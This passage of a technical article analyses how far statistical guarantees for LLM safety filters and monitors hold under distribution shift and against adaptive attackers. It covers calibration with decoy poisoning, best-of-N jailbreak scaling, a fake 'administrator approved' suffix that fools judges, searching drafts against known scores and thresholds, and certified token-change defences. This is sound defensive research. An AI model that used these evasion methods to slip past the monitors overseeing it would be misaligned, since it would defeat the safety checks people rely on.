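where each weight wᵢ is between 0 and 1. Nobody has to estimate a density ratio, and if the distribution hasn't changed, the loss is zero whatever the weights. Tibshirani and colleagues' method has no such protection if the estimated weights are wrong.

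If every collected attack comes from the same q, this bound is looser than the direct one. A distance of 0.05 gives a loss of up to 10 points, against 5 from total variation alone. It becomes useful when attacks change gradually, because then recent ones are closer to the next one. Suppose the distribution moves by at most 0.0002 in total variation from one attack to the next, and each attack gets 0.99 times the weight of the one after it. Barber and colleagues' formula then limits the loss to

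2 × 0.0002 / (1 − 0.99) = 4 percentage points.

A filter calibrated to miss 10% of attacks would miss at most 14%. With these weights, past attacks count as at most 99 in total, however many there are, so the filter can't guarantee a miss rate of 1% without blocking everything. Making the weights decay more slowly allows a lower target but increases how far the miss rate could exceed it.

On Australian electricity data from 1996 to 1999, this kind of weighting raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%, against a target of 90%, and slightly widened the intervals. The data drifted over time without an adversary trying to defeat the forecasts.

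A sudden change is much harder to handle. If the distribution switched k attacks ago, the loss of coverage is at most 0.99^k. That bound is still 37 percentage points after 100 attacks of the new kind, and it takes about 300, all of them labeled, to bring it below 5. Barber and colleagues say that if new data bear no resemblance to the old, no method, including theirs, can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

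The developer has to trust that attacks change slowly. Slow change is more plausible for ordinary users, whose habits shift over months, than for attackers who share a working jailbreak as soon as someone finds it.

### The worst distribution within a radius

Another option is to guard against every distribution near q. In 2017, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi did this for neural networks in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, using the Wasserstein distance to measure nearness. If q were a pile of sand to be reshaped into p, this distance would be the least average effort needed to move the grains, where the effort usually grows with how far each grain travels. The researchers trained networks against the worst distribution within a given radius of the data and computed an upper limit on the average loss for any distribution in that range. They described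 the guarantees as suited to "small to moderate" amounts of robustness.

Unlike density-ratio and Kullback–Leibler limits, a Wasserstein ball can include attacks that q never produces, provided they lie close to ones it does. But the ball also includes distributions worse than the one the developer fears. In the missing-language example, 5% of attacks score three points lower, so the average move is 0.15. The worst distribution with the same average move would leave most attacks unchanged and move those scoring between 0 and about 1.22 to just below the threshold. The filter would then miss 21.8% of attacks, over three times the true 6.4%.

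More recent certificates make the limits easier to compute, but the radius must still be chosen separately. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) combines the radius with a bound on how steeply the loss can change as the input changes, which existing verification programs can compute. Because a miss is all or nothing, the loss jumps at the threshold, so a developer would need a graded measure of failure to use this certificate. In *Concave Certificates* (2026), the bound depends on the radius rather than the number of examples.

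Aolaritei and colleagues use two radii, which suits attacks better. Every input may move a short distance, and a small share may move anywhere. If every attack can lower its score by up to 0.5 and another 5% can be anything at all, the miss rate in the example is at most

Φ(−1.5) + 0.05 = 6.7% + 5% = 11.7%.

If 5% of the threat distribution can move anywhere, for example, only a threshold that blocks everything can guarantee a miss rate below 5%. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) likewise gives a condition for this method's threshold to be finite, and hence useful.

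Cauchois and colleagues call the choice of radius a longstanding problem. They propose estimating it from variation within the existing data, a method they describe as well motivated "but still heuristic". Some evidence suggests that the radius shouldn't be tiny. When other researchers rebuilt the test sets for two standard image collections, following the original procedures, the error rates of published models rose by 50–100%, even though nobody was attacking the models.

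For text, what counts as "a short distance" depends on the encoder. A translation of a harmful request may be close to the original in one encoder's vectors and far away in another's. A radius is therefore more convincing when the distance corresponds to something concrete, such as sensor noise, than when it comes from an embedding chosen for convenience.

### A declared budget for the attacker

A developer can also limit what the attacker can do. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) considers AI agents that send emails or move money, with a judge that scores each proposed action before it takes effect. The attacker knows the judge's scoring function and threshold, and can alter what the judge reads by at most ρ, for example by inserting up to ρ tokens into a tool's output. The alteration doesn't change the action or whether it violates the policy.

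Let η be the largest increase in the judge's miss rate that such changes can cause, at any threshold. If calibration without an attacker keeps the risk of an unsafe episode to δ, and an episode has H steps, the risk under attack is at most

δ + H × η.

If the target risk δ is 1% over H = 10 steps, and error in the assumed distribution adds η = 0.5% to the miss rate at each step, the total risk can reach δ + Hη = 6%. To bring the risk back to δ, the developer can calibrate each step to a miss rate of δ/H − η instead of δ/H. This works only if someone has verified an upper limit on η that is below δ/H.

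Ray's experiments suggest that current judges are far from this. Adding a fixed 16-token suffix, which claimed that an administrator had already approved the request, raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges. Ray tested only this suffix, at one threshold, so the true η for 16 tokens is probably higher. Ray acknowledges that attacks like this give only a lower bound on η, while the theorem requires an upper bound.

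A stricter target also reduces usefulness. The judge Gemma-2-9B blocked 78% of harmless instructions when it was calibrated to miss at most 10% of violations, with no allowance for an attacker. Part of that is due to the small test set, which had 35 violations. Half of those were used for calibration, so the threshold had to catch every one of them.

Declaring a budget is an improvement when the developer can enforce it. For example, a system can cut tool outputs to a maximum length. The defence that erases up to d tokens from a prompt goes further, because a proof shows that an attacker gains nothing by appending up to d tokens. If nothing stops attackers from inserting 17 tokens, the claim that they will insert at most 16 is only a forecast.

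Even with the budget, the guarantee depends partly on q, because Ray's theorem assumes that the underlying violations at deployment resemble those in the calibration set. For example, it covers a known kind of theft with a misleading note attached, but not a new kind of theft.

### Reporting the break-even point

A developer who can't justify a particular radius can report the one at which the guarantee fails. Suppose the certified rate is 1% and the highest acceptable rate is 5%. The real rate stays within that limit if the total variation distance is at most 0.04, the density ratio is at most 5, or the divergence is at most 0.041 nats.

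These figures are easier to picture when translated into a specific worry. In the missing-language example, the miss rate stays below 5% as long as fewer than about one in 30 real attacks is in that language. A developer can look into this by having people who read the language review a random sample of traffic, including prompts that the filter passed.

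## Attackers who respond to the fitted distribution

A break-even point is useful when p differs from q by accident. An adaptive attacker chooses p after the developer has finalized the filter, and can pick the inputs on which the filter fails most often.

### From the average to the maximum

Let r(x) now be the probability that a harmful prompt x gets past the filter, and let S be the set of prompts that would serve the attacker's purpose. A certificate bounds the average of r(x) under q. The attacker cares about

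max over x in S of r(x).

Most filters always classify a given prompt the same way, so r(x) is either 0 or 1. The maximum is therefore 1 if S contains even one prompt that the filter misses, whether the certified rate is 10% or 0.01%.

None of the distance measures gives a useful bound against such an attacker. Suppose the filter misses 1% of prompts from the fitted distribution q, and the attacker sends only prompts from that 1%. The density ratio is then 100, the total variation distance is 0.99 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Each of these values gives an upper bound of 100% on the real failure rate.

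La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, prove a similar result for harmful requests split across several innocuous-looking messages. For any error rate above zero, they construct a distribution of conversations and a monitor that has a lower error rate on it but fails every time against an attacker who chooses the conversation. The monitor calls every conversation safe, and it is rarely wrong because harmful conversations are rare under the distribution. Testing it on attacks would expose the problem, because it misses all of them. But a monitor that catches 999 of 1,000 equally likely attacks has a missed-attack rate of only 0.1%, and it also fails every time against an attacker who knows the one it misses.

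Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, consider an attacker with limited strength, who can reword a request but not change its subject. Rewording can move the model's distribution over n possible answers by at most a distance ε. The attack counts as successful if the total probability of the H harmful answers reaches a small threshold τ. They prove that the attacker can find a working prompt with probability at least

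1 − c × [1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))],

where a is roughly (H − 1 − (n − 1)τ)/√((n − 1)τ(1 − τ)). The probability is over the models that training might produce. The number c measures how densely those models cluster in the safe region beyond the attacker's reach, compared with an even spread over all possible answer distributions.

With 1,001 possible answers, 11 of them harmful, and τ = 1%, a is 0. An attacker with ε = 0.05 then succeeds with probability at least 94% if c is 1, and at least 43% if c is 10. Once c reaches 18, the bound no longer guarantees the attacker any chance of success. Safety training aims to make c large, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular model has a working jailbreak, although Su and colleagues title it "Jailbreak is unavoidable".

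### What the attacker's knowledge is worth

The attacker still has to find a prompt that the filter misses. Suppose again that the filter's scores for harmful prompts are normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and that it misses the 2.3% that score below 0. Suppose also that the scores of the attacker's drafts follow the same distribution.

| What the attacker can see | What the attacker can achieve |
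|---|---|
| Nothing | Each submission has a 2.3% chance |
| Whether the filter accepts or refuses | About 44 submissions, on average, to find a prompt that then works every time |
| Scores, but not the threshold | A 50% chance on the first submission, by sending the lowest-scoring of 30 drafts |
| Scores and the threshold | Certain success on the first submission, after about 44 private drafts on average |

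An attacker who learns only whether each submission was accepted or refused can still turn a 2.3% failure rate into near-certain success by submitting new drafts until one gets through. But this search leaves about 43 blocked submissions in the developer's logs, which could give the attacker away. An attacker who can compute the scores and knows the threshold can test drafts in private until one would be accepted. These figures assume that the attacker learns nothing from one draft that would improve the next, so a capable attacker would need fewer attempts.

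Knowing q also shows an attacker which kinds of attack the developer never collected, such as those in the missing language. A density detector uses the fitted density as its score, so an attacker who has the density and the threshold can predict every verdict.

### Repeated attempts

If every attempt has the same independent chance r of success, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

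1 − (1 − r)^N.

Usually, though, some requests are much harder to get through than others. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation in a method they call SABER. They assume that r varies between requests according to a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. For large N, the share of requests that an attacker breaks within N attempts is then approximately

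1 − C × N^(−α),

where C depends on α and β. The value of α reflects how many requests have a success rate close to zero. A small α means that many do, so the last requests hold out for a long time. The next table compares a constant r of 1% with a Beta distribution that has the same average (α = 0.5, β = 49.5).

| Attempts per request | Broken if r is always 1% | Broken if r varies around 1% |
|---|---|---|
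| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.99% | 78% |
| 10,000 | Practically 100% | 93% |

Variation in the success rate slows the attacker down if the average stays the same. This may be why Jawad and colleagues' CRISP judge resisted repeated attempts better than expected from a constant rate.

Developers can still underestimate the risk if they measure each request separately. Suppose each attempt at a request has a 0.5% chance of success. There is a 61% chance that 100 attempts all fail, in which case the developer would record a success rate of zero and predict that the request will never succeed. In 1,000 attempts, there is a 99.3% chance of at least one success. SABER avoids this error by fitting the Beta distribution to all the requests together, so requests with no successes still have some predicted risk. To forecast from n attempts to N, it multiplies the share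 of requests with no successes by (n/N)^α. If 40% of requests have no successes after 100 attempts and α is 0.5, about 13% should still have none after 1,000.

Feng, Liu and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the share broken within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The request-by-request calculation was off by 12.04 points. SABER's forecasts were slightly too low in nine of the 12 combinations. The largest error, 6 points, was also an underestimate, so a developer should add a margin to the forecast.

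The number of attempts can also change which attack looks most dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other.

Like a failure rate, α and β describe the chosen set of requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues warn that the fitted values and every forecast may change if that set changes. The forecast also depends on the most resistant requests, whereas the extreme-value forecasts of Jones and colleagues depend on the most vulnerable ones, so a good fit for one is little evidence that the other fits well.

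Each turn of a conversation gives the attacker another chance. La Malfa and colleagues bound the probability of failure over N turns by N × δ, where δ is the monitor's highest miss rate on any dangerous conversation. Each conversation's miss rate is the probability, over the monitor's own randomness, that the monitor misses it. The bound assumes that a model which refused every message would cause no harm. With δ = 0.1% and ten turns, the risk is at most 1%. Because δ is a maximum, the developer can't replace it with an average miss rate under q. If the monitor is deterministic and misses even one dangerous conversation, δ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

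A monitor that sees only the last few prompts may also lack the context to tell whether an answer would be harmful. La Malfa and colleagues construct two conversations that differ only in the first prompt, which makes answering the final question harmful in one and helpful in the other. A monitor that cannot see the first prompt must treat the two final questions alike. It must either refuse both or risk harm, however accurate it was on its test conversations.

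### Attacks that change the scaling law

To forecast the effect of repeated attempts, a developer might measure the success rate of ordinary harmful requests and extrapolate the curve to more attempts. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that adversarial text can change the curve's shape as well as its height.

Let P be the probability that the model answers a randomly chosen prompt safely. The chance that k independent answers are all safe is the average of P^k over prompts. For large k, this average depends almost entirely on the safest prompts, because P^k falls to nearly zero for the rest. Halder and colleagues assume that P has an upper limit e^(−μ) and that the share of prompts within a small relative distance z of that limit is proportional to z^ν. They prove that the chance of only safe answers is then approximately

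C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk).

If some prompts are almost perfectly safe, the limit is 1 and μ is 0, so the exponential factor disappears, leaving a power law like SABER's. If even the safest prompts have some chance of a harmful answer under the attack, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates.

In experiments by Halder and colleagues, the safe-answer probabilities of the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct followed the power law without adversarial text, and the attack shifted the upper edge of these probabilities. For a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, the power law persisted under attack. They attribute the difference to the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training. This is plausible, but two models aren't much evidence for a general rule.

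The exponential factor can be hard to see in a small test. Suppose the safest prompts still get a safe answer 99.9% of the time under attack. After 100 samples, the factor is 0.90, which a developer could easily mistake for a slightly different constant C. After 10,000 samples, it is about 0.00005, and the power law would greatly overstate the share of prompts still unbroken.

Adversarial prompts don't always have this effect. SABER's tests also used attacks, and its power law predicted their results well up to 1,000 attempts. But a developer who has measured only ordinary prompts can't tell which law will apply once someone attacks the model.

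### Influence on the calibration data

An attacker who can contribute examples can change q itself. Suppose a developer calibrates a filter to catch 90% of collected attacks, and 20% of those are decoys that the filter always catches. It then has to catch only a share g of the genuine ones, where

0.2 + 0.8 × g = 0.9,

so g = 87.5%. If half the collection consists of decoys, g falls to 80%. In general, a share s of such decoys raises the permitted miss rate on genuine attacks from m to m/(1 − s).

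Decoys that the filter can't distinguish from harmless conversations do more damage. If they make up 5% of the collection, the filter has to catch 94.7% of genuine attacks to reach 90% overall, which means more false refusals. If they make up more than 10%, the filter can't reach 90% without catching some decoys, so it must also block a large share of harmless conversations. An attacker who wants to make the service unusable therefore needs fewer decoys than one who wants to weaken the filter substantially.

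The conformal proof no longer applies with either kind of decoy, because the collected attacks and the next genuine attack don't come from the same source. A developer can exclude decoys by accepting examples only from hired testers, but the testers' attacks may not resemble real ones. Density detectors that learn from ordinary traffic are even more vulnerable, because every user contributes to the data.

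### Detectors under adaptive testing

In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed attacks specifically against ten published detectors of adversarial images, including one based on density estimates, and defeated all ten. In later tests, detection also fell when the attacker had less information.

In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) tested 14 detectors on the old problem of telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs. Using only a detector's score, they searched for house numbers that it rated as most familiar. The table gives the AUROC for five of the detectors.

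| Detector | Ordinary house numbers | Worst case, small pixel changes | Worst case, newly generated house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow (density model) | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.000 |
| SNGP | 0.994 | 0.096 | 0.488 |
| OE | 0.997 | 0.566 | 0.620 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.616 |
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.893 |

SNGP, OE, ATOM and CSI performed almost identically on ordinary house numbers. Under the search for small pixel changes, SNGP did far worse than guessing, while ATOM, whose training included adversarial examples, performed almost as well as before. ATOM's advantage disappeared on newly generated house numbers, where CSI did best. Yoon and colleagues therefore argue for testing a wider range of variations, though their own tests cover only the variations they chose.

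In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) combined three signals from an image classifier, hoping that an attack which preserved one of them would disturb another. They first tested attacks that aimed to fool the classifier and ignored the detector. TriScore had the best average AUROC of 16 methods on each of four classifiers, but those averages were only 0.62 to 0.72. To catch 95% of the attacks, it would have to flag 71% to 89% of ordinary images.

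Gursoy and Mansard also tested attacks that took the detector into account, using a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary images. They state that TriScore is not robust to such an attacker.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested language-model defences against an attacker with full knowledge of the system. One defence was a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability and so amounts to a density detector. They attacked 12 combinations of three models and four deterministic defences, using 50 harmful requests. In 11 combinations the system refused none of the requests, and in the other it refused one. The researchers counted any answer without recognisable refusal wording as a failure of the defence, so some of those answers may have been useless to an attacker.

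In their comparison, a non-adaptive attack that ignored the perplexity filter succeeded 8% of the time with the filter in place. An attack with the same budget that targeted the whole system succeeded 88% of the time, and 99.3% with a larger budget. A developer who had collected only attacks of the first type could have certified a low failure rate that was valid for those attacks but not for attacks that targeted the whole system.

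### Secrecy, randomness and refitting

Developers can keep the filter and its data secret, which makes it harder for attackers to search privately for inputs the filter misses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that practical attackers usually know less than the one in their tests, so near-zero robustness in those tests doesn't make the defences worthless. Developers can also limit how much attackers search on the public system. If the filter misses 2.3% of attempts and the developer closes an account after ten blocked attempts, an attacker gets through on only about one account in five.

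But secrecy protects less if a prompt that evades one filter also evades another. In Gursoy and Mansard's tests, the images that evaded TriScore often evaded several other detectors too, though nobody had optimised them against those detectors. An attacker might therefore refine a prompt against a public filter and then send it to a private one.

A developer can also randomise the filter, for example by altering the prompt at random before checking it. Ideally, this would give every harmful prompt the same 2.3% chance of getting through. The maximum of r(x) would then equal the average, and a prompt that worked once would probably fail the next time. An attacker who made 100 attempts would still have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

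It is hard to tell whether randomness levels out r(x) like this or only makes the weak prompts harder to find. Under Chen and colleagues' attack, randomised defences kept refusal rates of 62% to 88%, far higher than deterministic ones did. They suspect that the true worst-case refusal rate is much lower, because the attacker could add enough text to change how a detector classifies the whole request. If they are right, the attack failed because randomness disrupted its search, and a better search might succeed.

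Refitting the filter on new attacks closes the gaps the developer has found. La Malfa and colleagues automate this by training an attacker model and a defender model against each other. They say OpenAI has used a similar method to train GPT-5.6. On 100 harmful objectives held out of training, the trained defender reduced the attack success rate from 17% to 7.7% for Qwen3.6-35B and from 63% to 48.5% for Gemma-4-26B. Gemma's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 0% to 5.8%.

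Those figures come from tests of the trained defender against the untrained attacker. The trained attacker was stronger, succeeding 29% and 74% of the time against the original models, so the improvement may be smaller against an opponent that has also adapted. After each refit, the next attacker will also respond to the new filter.

### Certificates for a few changed tokens

A worst-case certificate avoids this cycle because it covers every change of a stated size, whoever makes it. Chen and colleagues compute such certificates for detectors that check many randomly altered copies of a prompt and average the verdicts.

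A simple version of the defence makes copies of the prompt, hides each token in a copy with probability 0.9, and blocks the prompt if a detector flags at least 50% of the copies. If an attacker has replaced d tokens, a copy hides all of them with probability 0.9^d and then looks exactly like a copy of the original prompt. The attack can therefore reduce the share of flagged copies by at most 1 − 0.9^d. If the detector flags 99% of copies of the original, the defence can tolerate any six replacements, since they reduce that share by at most 1 − 0.9^6 ≈ 0.47, which leaves it above 50%.

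The drawback is that the detector has to recognise a harmful request from a tenth of its tokens. If the defence hid only half the tokens, a single replacement could lower the flagged share by 50 points, from 99% to 49%, and there would be no guarantee from this argument. Chen and colleagues tighten such bounds by finding the least favourable detector that would give the same result on the original prompt. They reduce this search to a knapsack problem.

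On AdvBench, a detector built on GPT-4o that replaced tokens at random instead of hiding them had an average certified radius of 2.02 token changes. A detector built on Llama-3-8B had an average radius of 6.41 when the attacker could change only tokens in a fixed region added to the prompt.

These radii are small compared with the changes an attacker can make to a text. An ordinary paraphrase changes more than two tokens, and a translation changes nearly all of them. As with the defence that erases appended tokens, the guarantee covers only requests that the detector detects in their original form, and the average radius applies only to AdvBench.

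### The false alarms that certainty can require

A developer who wants protection against every attack, not only small changes to known ones, may have to accept many false alarms. La Malfa and colleagues prove this for a simplified problem with n known fragments of text, in which one unknown combination of k fragments is harmful. The developer may examine T conversations, each with at most s different fragments, and learns whether answering each conversation would be unsafe.

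There are K = C(n, k) possible harmful combinations, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. One conversation can test at most κ = C(s, k) of them. Suppose the resulting monitor must flag the harmful combination with probability at least 1 − η, whichever one it is. Then, averaged over the possibilities, the share of combinations that it flags although they are safe is at least

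1 − η − (2Tκ + 1)/K.

If none of the examined conversations contains the harmful combination, the developer sees only "safe" labels and can't tell which untested combination is harmful. The developer can be 95% sure of flagging it only if the monitor flags nearly all the untested combinations.

With 100 fragments and harmful combinations of three, K is 161,700. If each conversation contains at most five fragments, κ is 10. After 1,500 conversations, a monitor that flags the harmful combination with 95% probability must also falsely flag, on average, at least 76% of the combinations. Yet another of their results is that about 1,500 randomly drawn conversations are enough to find, with 95% confidence, a rule that is wrong on at most 1% of conversations from the same distribution. Such a rule can miss the harmful combination entirely if that combination is rare, and an attacker would use that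 combination.

The bound depends heavily on what the developer can examine. With 10,000 conversations of the same size, it falls below zero, so it no longer implies any false alarms. If a single conversation could contain 99 of the 100 fragments, the developer could identify the harmful combination with 100 tests, each leaving out a different fragment. The theorem also assumes that every combination is initially equally likely to be the harmful one, whereas a real developer knows that some subjects are more dangerous than others.

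If the developer knows of a single counterexample, an unsafe conversation of five fragments, the number of possible harmful combinations falls from 161,700 to ten. Red-teaming can supply such examples before deployment, and a monitor built from them could block the harmful combination without refusing most of the safe ones.
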